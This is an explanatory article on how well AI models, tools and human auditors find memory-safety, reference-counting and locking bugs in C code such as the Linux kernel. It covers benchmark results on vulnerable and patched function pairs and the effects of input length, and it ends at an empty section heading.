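# Using AI models to audit low-level C code for memory safety and concurrency invariants: capabilities and limits

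## The errors in question and how they are looked for

Programmers still write most operating system kernels, many network servers and many media libraries in C, which leaves memory management to them. A C program asks for a block of memory, computes addresses inside it and later gives the block back. Ordinarily, neither the compiler nor the running program checks that an address still lies inside a block the program owns. A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it currently owns, within its bounds. A program that isn't memory-safe can crash, leak secrets or let an attacker take control. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how bugs in the Linux kernel (the privileged core of the Linux operating system) get from discovery to repair, attributes roughly 70% of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ codebases to memory-safety errors.

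Large language models, AI systems trained on text and source code, can read such programs and point to likely errors. They now report kernel bugs in large numbers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* attributes a significant fraction of security reports to AI-assisted code review. The developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that five to ten reports a day were arriving in early 2026, most of them correct, compared with two or three a week about two years earlier.

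### Four errors

The fragments below are toys, each with one mistake.

An out-of-bounds access is a read or write past the end of a buffer or before its start. In this function the buffer has room for 16 bytes and the length check lets 32 through:

```c
char *copy_name(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char *buf;

    if (len > 32)
        return NULL;
    buf = malloc(16);
    if (buf)
        memcpy(buf, src, len);
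    return buf;
}
```

Everything a reader needs is in the fragment: a 16, a 32 and a copy of `len` bytes. (It isn't always this easy. Delete the check and the function may be perfectly correct, provided that every caller passes a length of 16 or less, and then the answer lies in the callers.)

A use-after-free is the use of an object after the program has released its memory. Here the release and the use sit in different files:

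```c
/* session.c */
void session_close(struct session *s)
{
    list_remove(&s->node);
    free(s);
}

/* timeout.c */
void on_timeout(struct session *s)
{
    session_close(s);
    record_usage(s->user_id, s->bytes_sent);
}
```

`session_close` is fine by itself, but `on_timeout` reads two fields of the session after `session_close` has freed it, when the allocator may already have given the memory to another part of the program. Someone reading only `timeout.c` cannot tell that this is an error, because `session_close` might only mark the session as closed. In a kernel, the free and the use can be even further apart, in the code for two different system calls (requests from a program to the kernel).

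Where several parts of a program share an object, programmers often keep a reference count, a counter of how many users the object has, and free the object only when the counter reaches zero. *Towards Linux Kernel Memory Safety* (2017) calls such schemes historically error-prone, since one missed increment or decrement, often on a path that rarely runs, gives either a memory leak or a use-after-free. This function leaks:

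```c
int sensor_start(struct bus *bus, int id)
{
    struct device *dev = bus_find(bus, id); /* raises dev's count */

    if (!dev)
        return -ENODEV;
    if (power_on(dev) != 0)
        return -EIO;                        /* count stays raised */
    calibrate(dev);
    device_put(dev);                        /* lowers it again */
    return 0;
}
```

If `power_on` fails, the function returns early and skips `device_put`. The reference count can then never fall to zero, so the program never frees the device. The comments make the bug obvious, but real code seldom has such comments, and a reader can't tell from the name `bus_find` that the caller must later decrement the count.

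Linux device drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware, have many errors of this sort. Hattori, Kobayashi and Sakayori (2026), in *Automatic Detection of Reference Counting Bugs in Linux Kernel Drivers*, got 45 patches merged into the kernel, 41 of which add a missing decrement on an error path. They also fixed the opposite mistake in a driver that lowered an object's count after calling a lookup function that had already lowered it, which caused a use-after-free. The extra decrement would have been necessary after a lookup function that leaves it to the caller. *Detecting Kernel Refcount Bugs* attributes the problem partly to different developers writing functions of the same module without always knowing the details of each other's code. Accounting errors, in which a counter or charge no longer matches what it should count, also include the same mistakes with memory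 pages or quotas.

A concurrency invariant is a rule that must hold whatever the order in which threads run, such as "touch this field only under this lock". (A lock is an object that only one thread can hold at a time.)

```c
struct queue {
    struct lock lock;
    struct item *head;
};

void queue_drop_first(struct queue *q)
{
    struct item *it;

    lock(&q->lock);
    it = q->head;
    if (it)
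        q->head = it->next;
    unlock(&q->lock);
    free(it);
}

int queue_first_id(struct queue *q)
{
    return q->head ? q->head->id : -1;
}
```

If a thread in `queue_first_id` has just fetched `head` when another thread runs `queue_drop_first` to completion, the first thread then reads `id` from freed memory. The function always works with a single thread.

Whether the missing lock is an error depends on a rule the fragment doesn't contain. The structure has a lock and a pointer side by side, but standard C has no way to record that the lock protects the pointer. If every caller of `queue_first_id` already holds the lock, the function is correct. According to *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (Dossche, Abrath and Coppens, 2024), most locking rules in the kernel are implicit, and developers judge from experience and related code which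 lock a field needs. The rules also have legitimate exceptions. Code that initialises an object needs no lock while no other thread can reach the object, and some fast code deliberately checks a field without the lock, then checks it again once it holds the lock.

Kernel developers have begun to write some of these rules down. *Compiler-Based Context Analysis*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes an annotation, `__guarded_by(&lock)`, that a programmer puts next to a field so that the compiler can warn about accesses made without holding the lock. Each module has to opt in, the feature needs version 22 or later of the Clang compiler, and enabling it for the whole kernel currently produces numerous false warnings.

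Recognizing the out-of-bounds write takes a few lines of code and some arithmetic, while recognizing the use-after-free, the leaked reference and the unlocked read requires knowing what other functions, files or threads do. Bai and colleagues list lock order, reference-count balance and object ownership among the conventions that no test suite encodes. One of their examples is a deadlock in io_uring, a kernel interface for input and output, where two code paths took the same two locks in opposite orders, though neither path was wrong on its own. Experienced developers also break these conventions. One fix in the kernel's networking code took a reference on an object that does not exist for sockets in one particular state, and a second patch had to correct it. At least 4.1% of the fixes in Bai and colleagues' collection repair another fix in it.

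### Static analysis, fuzzing and human audit

Static analysis checks source code by fixed rules or data-flow computation, without running it. DrvHorn, a tool built by Hattori and colleagues, uses a solver to check the reference-count rule. It generates a small program that calls a driver's start-up function and asserts that, if start-up failed, every count is back where it began. It then removes code that doesn't affect the counts, and the solver searches for a path that breaks the assertion. Locks have no such general rule, so the tool of Dossche and colleagues infers one from the code. If nearly all accesses to a field happen under a certain lock, it treats the others as suspect. Neither tool needs the hardware, and both can cover code that no test reaches. Static analysis also produces false positives, reports of bugs that are not there, because an analyser has to approximate which object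 a pointer refers to and which functions can run at the same time, and these approximations are sometimes wrong. DrvHorn reported bugs in 777 of 3,387 drivers, but 232 of those reports were false, and it ran out of time on another 807 drivers.

Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. For a library, a small test driver feeds each input to the code under test; for a kernel, the fuzzer generates sequences of system calls. An invalid write often does no visible harm when it happens, so testers compile the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that reports the access immediately. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)* explains the mechanism. In the mode meant for debugging, every 8 bytes of memory have one "shadow" byte. It holds 00 if all 8 bytes are accessible, a number from 1 to 7 if only that many are, and a negative value for freed memory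 and for the padding around objects. The compiler inserts a check of the shadow byte before each access. The buffer in `copy_name` would have two shadow bytes of 00 followed by a negative one, so a 17-byte copy triggers a report, which includes where the program allocated the memory. If no input is longer than 16 bytes, there is no report. KASAN does not report the leak in `sensor_start` because the leak makes no invalid access. For races, the kernel has a separate detector, which Linux kernel documentation's *The Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer (KCSAN)* describes as sampling memory accesses with watchpoints. It can catch only collisions that happen while it runs.

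In a human audit, someone who knows the conventions reads the code, follows calls into other files and compares each function with its neighbours. This is slow. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 concurrency bugs for *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* and often needed several hours of reasoning for a single code change. Yet of the 85 bugs whose discovery they could trace, developers had found 65.9% by hand and automated tools the rest. One reason is that 45% of the 200 depend on hardware or configurations missing from the virtual machines of syzbot, Google's continuous kernel-fuzzing service, so they cannot show up there. Concurrency bugs also survived for 1,258 days on average, against 765 for kernel bugs in general. The sample ends in June 2023, before AI models took much part in auditing.

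### Three ways to use a model

The simplest method is a single prompt, in which a researcher pastes in a function or a file and asks whether it contains an error. The model has only the pasted code to work from, so it can settle the `on_timeout` case only if the researcher also pasted `session.c`. This set-up takes few resources and is easy to repeat, so it suits controlled tests.

An agent is a model that can use tools to list directories, search for a name, open files and often compile and run programs. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general-purpose coding agents of this kind. An agent that comes across `bus_find` can look up how the function affects the reference count. Because the agent also chooses which files to read, it may miss a bug because it misjudged the code or because it never opened the file.

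In the remaining arrangement, an ordinary program makes those choices. The program around a model that determines what it reads, which tools it has and how its answers are checked is called a harness. (Agents have one too, but theirs leaves the route through the code largely to the model.) REVELIO (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes through a project's C and C++ source files one by one, leaving out test code. An inexpensive model reads each file several times from different angles and lists possible bugs, and the harness filters, merges and ranks them. A stronger model then tries to build an input that triggers each of the top suspicions, and REVELIO reports a bug only if a sanitizer confirms it. Hou and colleagues let the inexpensive model err on the side of too many suspicions because a later step can easily discard the wrong ones. Requiring a sanitizer's confirmation means that such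 a system can miss real bugs, such as a leaked reference or a race that needs unlucky timing, because they may give the sanitizer nothing to detect.

### Recall, precision and base rate

Recall is the share of real bugs that a method reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs. The base rate is the share of the examined code that contains a bug. A small check by Gong and colleagues illustrates all three. They searched the messages of 376,288 kernel commits (recorded changes to the code) for words such as "deadlock" and "race" to find concurrency fixes. To test this filter, they read 100 random commits by hand and found 5 true concurrency fixes, a base rate of 5%. The filter had picked 17 of the 100, and 3 of those were right. Its recall was 3 out of 5, or 60%, and its precision was 3 out of 17, about 18%. With only 5 true cases, one more or one fewer correct pick would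 have changed the recall by 20 percentage points.

Authors use "false positive rate" in two senses. Hattori and colleagues give DrvHorn a rate of 29.9%, meaning the share of its reports that were false, or 100% minus its precision. In statistics the phrase usually means the share of clean items that a method wrongly flags. In that sense the keyword filter's rate is about 15% (14 of the 95 other commits), even though 82% of what it picked was wrong. The gap between 15% and 82% comes from the low base rate, and it widens as bugs get rarer.

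Low precision creates work for maintainers. The kernel's guidance on security bugs warns that the volume of AI-assisted reports overloads them, and that they sometimes have to ignore reports because of their poor quality. Recall is harder to measure in real software, because nobody knows how many bugs are still in it. Researchers mostly measure it on bugs that someone has already found and fixed.

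## Tests on single functions

The easiest way to measure recall on known bugs is to give a model one C function, ask whether it is vulnerable, and check the answer against what developers later found. Researchers take the functions from commits that fix CVEs, which are known vulnerabilities with public identifiers, and label the earlier version of each changed function as vulnerable.

These tests also need harmless functions, and the difficulty depends on where those functions come from. If they come from unrelated code, a model can score well just by reacting to risky-looking code. For example, a function that copies network data into a buffer looks riskier than one that formats a date, whether or not it has a bug. A vulnerable/patched pair prevents this by using the same function before and after its fix. The model has to flag the old version and clear the new one. For `copy_name`, the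 toy function with a 16-byte buffer, the patched version would differ only in using 16 instead of 32 in its length check. A model that just reacts to the `memcpy` call will give the same answer for both versions and be wrong about one of them.

### A small model on 71 pairs

De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, ran the easy and the hard comparison on the same functions. They used 71 pairs of C and C++ functions from real CVE fixes and added 200 benign functions. Their model, Intern-Decision-4B, is small, with about 4.5 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. It is a "decision model", which takes a function and a fixed question and returns a score for each permitted answer, without an explanation. Here the score for a memory-safety problem runs from 0 to 1.

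The results are reported as AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. With 71 vulnerable and 200 benign functions there are 14,200 pairs, and an AUC of 0.73 means that the vulnerable function scored higher in about 10,400 of them, again counting ties as half. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a decent AUC and still have no threshold at which its yes-or-no answers are very useful.

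Intern-Decision-4B reached 0.73 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.79) against the benign functions and 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) against the patched versions, so it did only slightly better than chance on the patched versions. Within pairs, the vulnerable version scored higher in 30 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 16.

One of the pairs comes from cJSON, a C library for the JSON data format, and concerns CVE-2025-57052, which is public and fixed. The function turns the text of an array index into a number, and its loop should run as long as the current character is a digit. The whole fix is one token in the loop condition:

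```c
/* before */
(pointer[position] >= '0') && (pointer[0] <= '9')

/* after */
(pointer[position] >= '0') && (pointer[position] <= '9')
```

The old condition compares the current character with '0' but the first character with '9'. If the text starts with a digit, the upper-bound check always passes, so later letters count as digits and end up in the index. The CVE record describes the result as an out-of-bounds access. Intern-Decision-4B gave the vulnerable version 0.307 and the patched one 0.294. A programmer reading the loop closely would probably notice the stray `[0]`. But the function only computes a number, and whether a wrong number leads to a bad memory access depends on the code that uses it.

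More parameters did not help much. A decision model with 27 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.74 against benign code and 0.56 against patched code. The patched set was slightly larger and included some pairs in other languages. Six other small classifiers had AUCs from 0.50 to 0.62 against patched code. Their yes-or-no answers varied far more than their AUCs. At a threshold of 0.5, one flagged 84% of the benign functions and another flagged nothing.

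### What the false positives cost

At that threshold, Intern-Decision-4B flagged 15% of the vulnerable functions and 6% of the benign ones. On the test set, that was about 11 vulnerable and 12 benign functions, so nearly half of the flags were correct.

Real code has a much lower base rate. De Wachter and colleagues assume one real bug per 200 candidates when they evaluate models under realistic conditions. At that rate, a project with 20,000 functions has 100 vulnerable functions and 19,900 others. The model flags 15 of the vulnerable functions and 6% of the others, or about 1,194. Precision is 15 out of 1,209, a little over 1%. Someone who reads every flagged function opens about 80 of them for each bug and still misses the 85 bugs that the model did not flag.

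That is still about 2.5 times better (15% divided by 6%) than reading at random, which would take 200 functions per bug. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 6% to below 0.08%. The rates also aren't very stable. When De Wachter and colleagues served the same model with different software, they got a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 7%, while the AUCs hardly changed. For these reasons, they use the scores only to decide which functions to read first.

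Larger models find more bugs, but they also flag more harmless code. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 150 unpaired functions in C, Java and Python, 78 of them vulnerable. A detection counted only if the model also named the right category of error. Recall ranged from 74% for GPT-5.4, run without reasoning, to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The false positive rate (the share of benign functions flagged) ranged from 15% for Codex 5.3 to 46% for Gemini 3 Flash. False positives were worst in C. Four of the six models caught at least 95% of the vulnerable C functions, but at most 58% of their C reports were right, which is not much better than flagging everything.

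If Codex 5.3 kept its 82% detection rate and 15% false positive rate on the 20,000 functions, it would find 82 of the 100 bugs and raise about 3,000 false alarms, a precision under 3%. The lowest false positive rate in the test, 9.7%, came from a security model built by the company Dahiya and colleagues work for. At that rate, precision would be about 4%.

### Frontier models on pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran the paired test on much stronger models than Intern-Decision-4B, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. They collected 5,705 C and C++ pairs and drew 1,000 for the main test. In half of these, someone had reproduced the bug by running the code. Each model judged each function three times without seeing the other version, and the majority verdict counted.

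For each pair, the model may flag only the vulnerable version (the correct answer), both versions, neither, or only the non-vulnerable version. The table gives the share of the 1,000 pairs with each outcome. Qwen3-8B is a small open model, and the last row gives the result expected from random guessing.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
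| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 points |
| Coin flip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 score lower than a coin flip in the first column. A model that ignores the code and flags any function with a fixed probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right, which is 25% at p = 0.5, and reverses just as many. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs. The result equals the rate at which a model flags vulnerable versions minus the rate at which it flags patched ones, so it is zero for any such guesser. GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the patched ones.

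The frontier models can tell the two versions of a function apart to some extent. When Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different answers, it labeled both correctly about nine times in ten, compared with roughly two in three for Qwen3-8B. But it gave different answers for only a fifth of the pairs. In the whole study, which included 61 open models, 64 of 68 models gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have if the two answers were independent. For 37 of the 68, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

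Scores on separate functions hide whether a model can tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a set that is half vulnerable, a model that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2 also had an F1 of 0.67, the highest among the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested through commercial interfaces, but it had one of the lowest shares of correct pairs. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 was strongly correlated with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and only weakly correlated with the share it got right (0.16).

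Older scores should be read with this in mind. Cichoń and Dmitruk point to a 2025 benchmark on which GPT-4o had an F1 of 66% but got only 1% of the pairs right. The paired test goes back to *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset. GPT-4 got about 13% of its pairs right when it reasoned step by step, which they judged no better than random guessing. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk found 9% for Opus 4.8, 8% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for Grok 4.3, each give or take about 5 points. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it shows no sign of the large gains that models made on most other coding tasks over those two years.

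Security training has done little to change this. The seven security-tuned open models in the study scored between −3 and +4 points on correct minus reversed. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested models on systems software before and after fine-tuning, or further training on the task. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk, every model from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1-mini got between 49% and 54% of the functions right, because each tended to give the same answer for both functions in a pair.

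Scores depend on how the test is set up. Large models do better than small ones when graders also judge the explanation. On one such benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5% of the pairs right and Qwen3-4B got 7.5%, which suggests that small models label some pairs correctly by luck. The best result that Cichoń and Dmitruk cite, 64% on 435 PrimeVul pairs, comes from a pipeline of several models that first writes down what the code is supposed to do. In *TREAT* (2025), the model sees both versions at once and labels each, which lets it compare them to find where to look. An auditor never has the patched version, so this test is further from real use.

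The newest frontier models tested were ones like Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, so the results don't include OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November 2026. Newer models may well do better on the same pairs.

### Memory bugs by type

*SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models of an earlier generation, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on memory errors. It used 1,078 samples, most of them C or C++, half vulnerable and half patched. When the question did not name a type of error, precision was 32% and recall 31%. Random flagging would give a precision of 50%, so on these figures the models flagged patched samples more often than vulnerable ones. Naming the suspected type of error raised precision by only 5%.

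The models did best on double frees, where a program releases the same block twice, with 65% precision and 50% recall. They did worst on buffer overflows, with 34% precision and recall. Wang and colleagues think this is because a double free has a recognisable shape, the same call appearing more than once, while an overflow often depends on user input and indirect memory accesses. The test on patched code was also demanding, because a patched double free typically still has several calls to `free`, with the pointer set to null after each, and a reader has to notice that this makes the later calls harmless. GPT-4o called one such function vulnerable in one of ten runs at its minimum randomness setting.

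They also made 14 kinds of small edits to the code, such as renaming variables, adding comments or inserting functions that never run. Renaming functions lowered precision by 5% to 10%. DeepSeek-R1 flagged a correct function after a call to `strcpy` became `vulnerable_strcpy`, and gave the name as its reason. Llama-70B found a use-after-free in one sample but missed it when the same code had an extra line break. These are older models, and current ones may not make the same mistakes. The pattern does fit the paired results, though, in that names and general appearance strongly influence the verdict.

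### What the function leaves out

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) argues that in most cases nobody could tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable. The study sampled 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets (BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul). Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking them against the original fixes and confirmed 151 of the 300 as the real source of a vulnerability. A reader could not have established the vulnerability from the function's own code in any of the 151.

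In 43% to 52% of the cases, depending on the dataset, the missing information was in another function that the code calls. For example, in CVE-2019-14816, a heap overflow in Linux wireless code, the function copies data that it gets from a lookup function, and whether the copy can overflow depends on what the lookup can return. In another 40% to 47%, the missing information was in the arguments. For example, a function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by a parameter without checking for zero, and it is only vulnerable if some caller can pass zero. The rest depended on global variables, macros, type definitions or the system on which the program runs.

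They then took functions labelled secure, and for 82 of 90 they could invent a plausible surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable. This makes the tests look worse and the models look better. A reader who flags every function that some caller could break will flag most functions, patched or not. GPT-5.2 may have done something similar when it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, and a cautious human reviewer without access to the callers might do the same.

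The figure of 151 out of 151 partly results from the strict standard Risse and colleagues used. They asked whether the code proves a vulnerability, but a missing length check is a good reason to look at the callers even when it proves nothing. They also counted only the called function as vulnerable when developers could have put the missing check in either that function or its caller, which makes dependence on callers more common. Still, the two researchers agreed on 98% of the functions when they judged context, and even a much looser standard would leave many pairs undecidable.

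Cichoń and Dmitruk found evidence that the text of a function contains some information about whether it is vulnerable that models don't use in their verdicts. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the internal activations of open models reading the functions. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probe typically ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one 78% of the time. The written verdicts of the six models they examined most closely scored 50% to 57% on the full set of pairs. However, fixes usually add code, and the patched version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. Where the fix had removed code, the probe's score fell to about 55%. The probe therefore seems to have learned what an added check looks like, which helps on this test but doesn't show that it can tell whether the check was needed. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs,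 so it isn't clear what the best possible score would be.

### Wrong labels and leaked answers

In the same work, Risse and colleagues found that of the 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each dataset, only 39 in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul contained a vulnerability. The wrong labels have three main causes. Devign identified fixes by searching commit messages for security words, and some of those commits had nothing to do with security. A real fix often changes other functions as well. For example, if the repaired function gains a length parameter, every caller has to pass it. Developers also tidy up unrelated code in the same commit.

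This is worse than ordinary noise for a paired test. If a function changed only because it now passes an extra argument, neither version has a bug, and a model that correctly clears both is marked as failing. This must explain some of the low pair scores, though how much is unknown. Reproduced bugs make up half of Cichoń and Dmitruk's sample, which should limit the effect there.

Models can also score well on datasets with wrong labels. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the word counts of each function, without order or structure. Its F1 was 86% on BigVul and 62% on Devign, where the best published methods reached 96% and 68%. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, against 48% for the best method, so word counts are less predictive of the labels in that dataset. Counting words is not a way to find bugs, so a high score on BigVul is very weak evidence that a method can find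 them. In their survey, 53 of 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection in leading venues from 2020 to 2024 used BigVul, Devign or ReVeal.

Another problem is leakage, where the model may have seen the test functions or their fixes during training. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models in security. Outsiders usually can't check commercial models for it because the companies don't disclose their training data. Wang and colleagues used only bugs reported after September 2024, the latest training cutoff among their models, though they admit that similar code may still have been in the training data. Leakage can also happen on a smaller scale within a prompt, when researchers show a model solved examples before the real question. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) guards against this by removing a whole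 pair from the test if either half serves as an example, and by checking that no test function is identical to one in the prompt.

Four of the five public benchmarks that Cichoń and Dmitruk used are older than every model they tested, so the models' training data may include both the bugs and the fixes. Such leakage would normally raise scores, so it can't explain why frontier models do so badly on pairs, and their results might have been even lower without it.

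## How input length and a bug's position affect detection

A single function often doesn't contain enough code to determine whether it has a bug. Giving the model more code can provide the missing context, but it also adds places to look and harmless lines that resemble mistakes. To measure how much the extra code hinders detection, a researcher has to keep the bug the same and change the surrounding code. Few published experiments do this, and the clearest one on C code is a blog post.

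### One kernel bug in two inputs

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, May 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on CVE-2025-37778, a bug in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that serves files over the SMB network protocol. The bug, now fixed, is a use-after-free in which the login code frees a session's user record while other code can still reach it. Heelan had found it by hand during a recent audit, so it is unlikely to have been in o3's training data.

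The smaller input contained the code that handles login requests, the functions it calls down to a depth of three, and the code that receives requests, routes them and closes connections. It was about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). The larger input contained the handlers for every SMB command and was about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. Heelan gave o3 no tools, asked it to look only for use-after-free errors, and urged it to report nothing rather than something doubtful. Heelan ran o3 100 times on each input. The intervals in the table come from applying the exact binomial method to Heelan's counts.

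| Model | Input | Runs that found the bug | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 | 3.5% to 15.2% |
| o3 | 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% |

On the smaller input, o3 also concluded in 66 of the 100 runs that there was no bug, and it produced 28 false positives. With the 8 correct runs, these add up to 102. Heelan counts the 66 as runs and the 28 as reports, so a couple of runs may have contained two reports, but the post does not explain the difference. The discrepancy has little effect on the ratio of about three and a half false reports to each correct one.

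If the true rate were the same for both inputs, a gap as large as 8 against 1, in either direction, would turn up about 3 or 4 times in 100. So the longer input probably did reduce detection, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The true rates could be 12% and 0.5%, or 6% and 3%. The evidence for a gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.7 is weaker still, since a difference of 8 against 3 would arise by chance about one time in five.

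If the measured rates are right, finding the bug in the larger input costs about 30 times as much. At 8% per run, 36 runs on the smaller input give a 95% chance of finding the bug at least once. At 1%, the larger input needs about 300 runs, each on nearly four times as many tokens. But the larger input covers all the handlers, while the smaller one covers only login. Someone who didn't know where the bug was would have to pay for a separate set of small-input runs on each handler.

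The additional 9,000 lines also contained a second, previously unknown bug of the same kind, in the code for logging off. In one of the larger runs, o3 missed the original bug but reported this one. Heelan confirmed it, and it became CVE-2025-37899. A longer input can therefore lower the chance of finding any particular bug and still reveal a valuable one, because it contains more bugs. It also produces more noise, and Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

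Heelan also chose a call depth of three because including all the code relevant to the known bug required it. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have stopped at two and left out relevant code, or gone to four and added thousands of lines. With only two input sizes tested, it is unclear whether detection falls steadily with length or drops sharply at some point. Heelan's rule of thumb was that o3 had a reasonable chance on problems that fit in fewer than 10,000 lines. The measured detection rate of 8% at a third of that length suggests the rule is too optimistic, unless he meant a reasonable chance over dozens of attempts.

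### The same bug at different places in a file

Heelan did not vary the bug's position in the input. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, varied both length and position, with far more cases. But they tested models of the GPT-4 era (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two Mixtral models) on web vulnerabilities, not memory errors in C. Their 794 vulnerable files, nearly two thirds of them PHP, contain cross-site scripting (a page runs user input as code), SQL injection (user input becomes part of a database command) or path traversal (user input gives access to files outside the intended folder).

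Each model received a whole file and the name of one type of bug, and had to say whether the file contained it and copy out the faulty line. An answer counted as correct only if the real fix changed that line. GPT-4o found 57% of the path traversals, 51% of the SQL injections and 31% of the cross-site scripting bugs.

Sovrano and colleagues then used statistical regression to estimate how the chance of detection changes with file size and with the number of characters before the bug. For all three bug types, the chance fell as files got larger and as bugs appeared later. Real files can't separate the two causes, because a bug deep inside a file can only occur in a long file. A model that guesses also has more wrong lines to pick from in a long file.

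So they ran a second experiment with 15 of the bugs, five of each type. They put each faulty piece of code into a block of about 500 characters and built files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters around it, using other code from the bug's original file or project as filler. In each file size they moved the block from the beginning to the end in steps of 500 characters. That gave 8, 16, 32 and 50 positions, and 530 files for each type of bug. They ran every model on every file five times.

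Longer files and later bug positions both lowered detection again, and position had the stronger effect. In files of 16,000 and 25,000 characters, models did best when the bug was near the beginning and often missed it near the end. The lines they wrongly named in these files also clustered in about the first 6,000 characters, whereas in files of 4,000 and 8,000 characters they were spread fairly evenly. Other research on long texts had reported that models overlook material in the middle while using the beginning and the end. Sovrano and colleagues saw no recovery towards the end, so they named the effect "lost in the end".

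They suspect that the models learned where bugs usually are. Most bugs in their collection of real files lie within the first 10,000 characters, and the models' wrong guesses in the longest files had a similar distribution. The answer format may also contribute, because the models had to name one line. A model that settled on the first suspicious line would miss any bug after it, however well it had read the rest. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. The effect might be weaker if models could list every line they suspect.

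It is unclear how much of this carries over to C. The largest files, at 25,000 characters, are only about 6,700 tokens, a quarter of Heelan's smaller input. Current models clearly have some use on kernel source files, and they would have almost none if they had the same weakness at that length. The bugs are also different. A SQL injection usually has one line where user input joins a command, which an experimenter can move around the file. A use-after-free involves at least a free and a later use, often in different functions, and may depend on a lock taken somewhere else. The distance between these places may matter more than how far down the file they are.

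### Splitting the file

Splitting files into smaller chunks can help models find bugs that they miss in long inputs. Sovrano and colleagues divided the 794 files into chunks of at most 6,500, 3,000, 1,500 or 500 characters, without breaking any lines, and asked the same question about each chunk. Recall rose by over 37% on average with the best chunk size for each model and type of bug.

That is a relative gain; average recall across the 18 combinations of model and bug type rose from 38% to 51%, or about 12 percentage points. The weakest results improved most. GPT-3.5 went from 19% to 38% on cross-site scripting, while GPT-4 Turbo went only from 60% to 66% on path traversal.

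Part of the rise comes from the procedure. The median file with a cross-site scripting bug has about 8,700 characters, so splitting it into 500-character chunks turns one question into about 18. Each chunk has perhaps fifteen lines, so a model that answers yes has a fair chance of naming the right line. The best chunk size was also chosen using the same files that produced the score, which inflates the result a little.

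But precision fell, because each file now had many chunks without a bug and the models flagged some of them. Sovrano and colleagues traced most of the false positives to missing context. For example, all six models flagged a database command that included user input when the code that cleaned the input was in another chunk. Risse and colleagues described the same problem for single functions, where the check that makes a line safe may be in a caller.

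The best chunk size depended on how much context the bug needed. For cross-site scripting, 500 characters, shorter than a typical function, worked best for five of the six models. For path traversal, the two GPT-4 models did best with 6,500 characters, the largest size tested. A chunk size that works well for one kind of bug can cause models to miss another, and use-after-free and locking errors in C surely need more context.

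Many later systems split their input anyway. Hou and colleagues' REVELIO goes through a project one source file at a time. De Wachter and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which function-sized slices gave better results than whole files.

### Why longer functions can be easier

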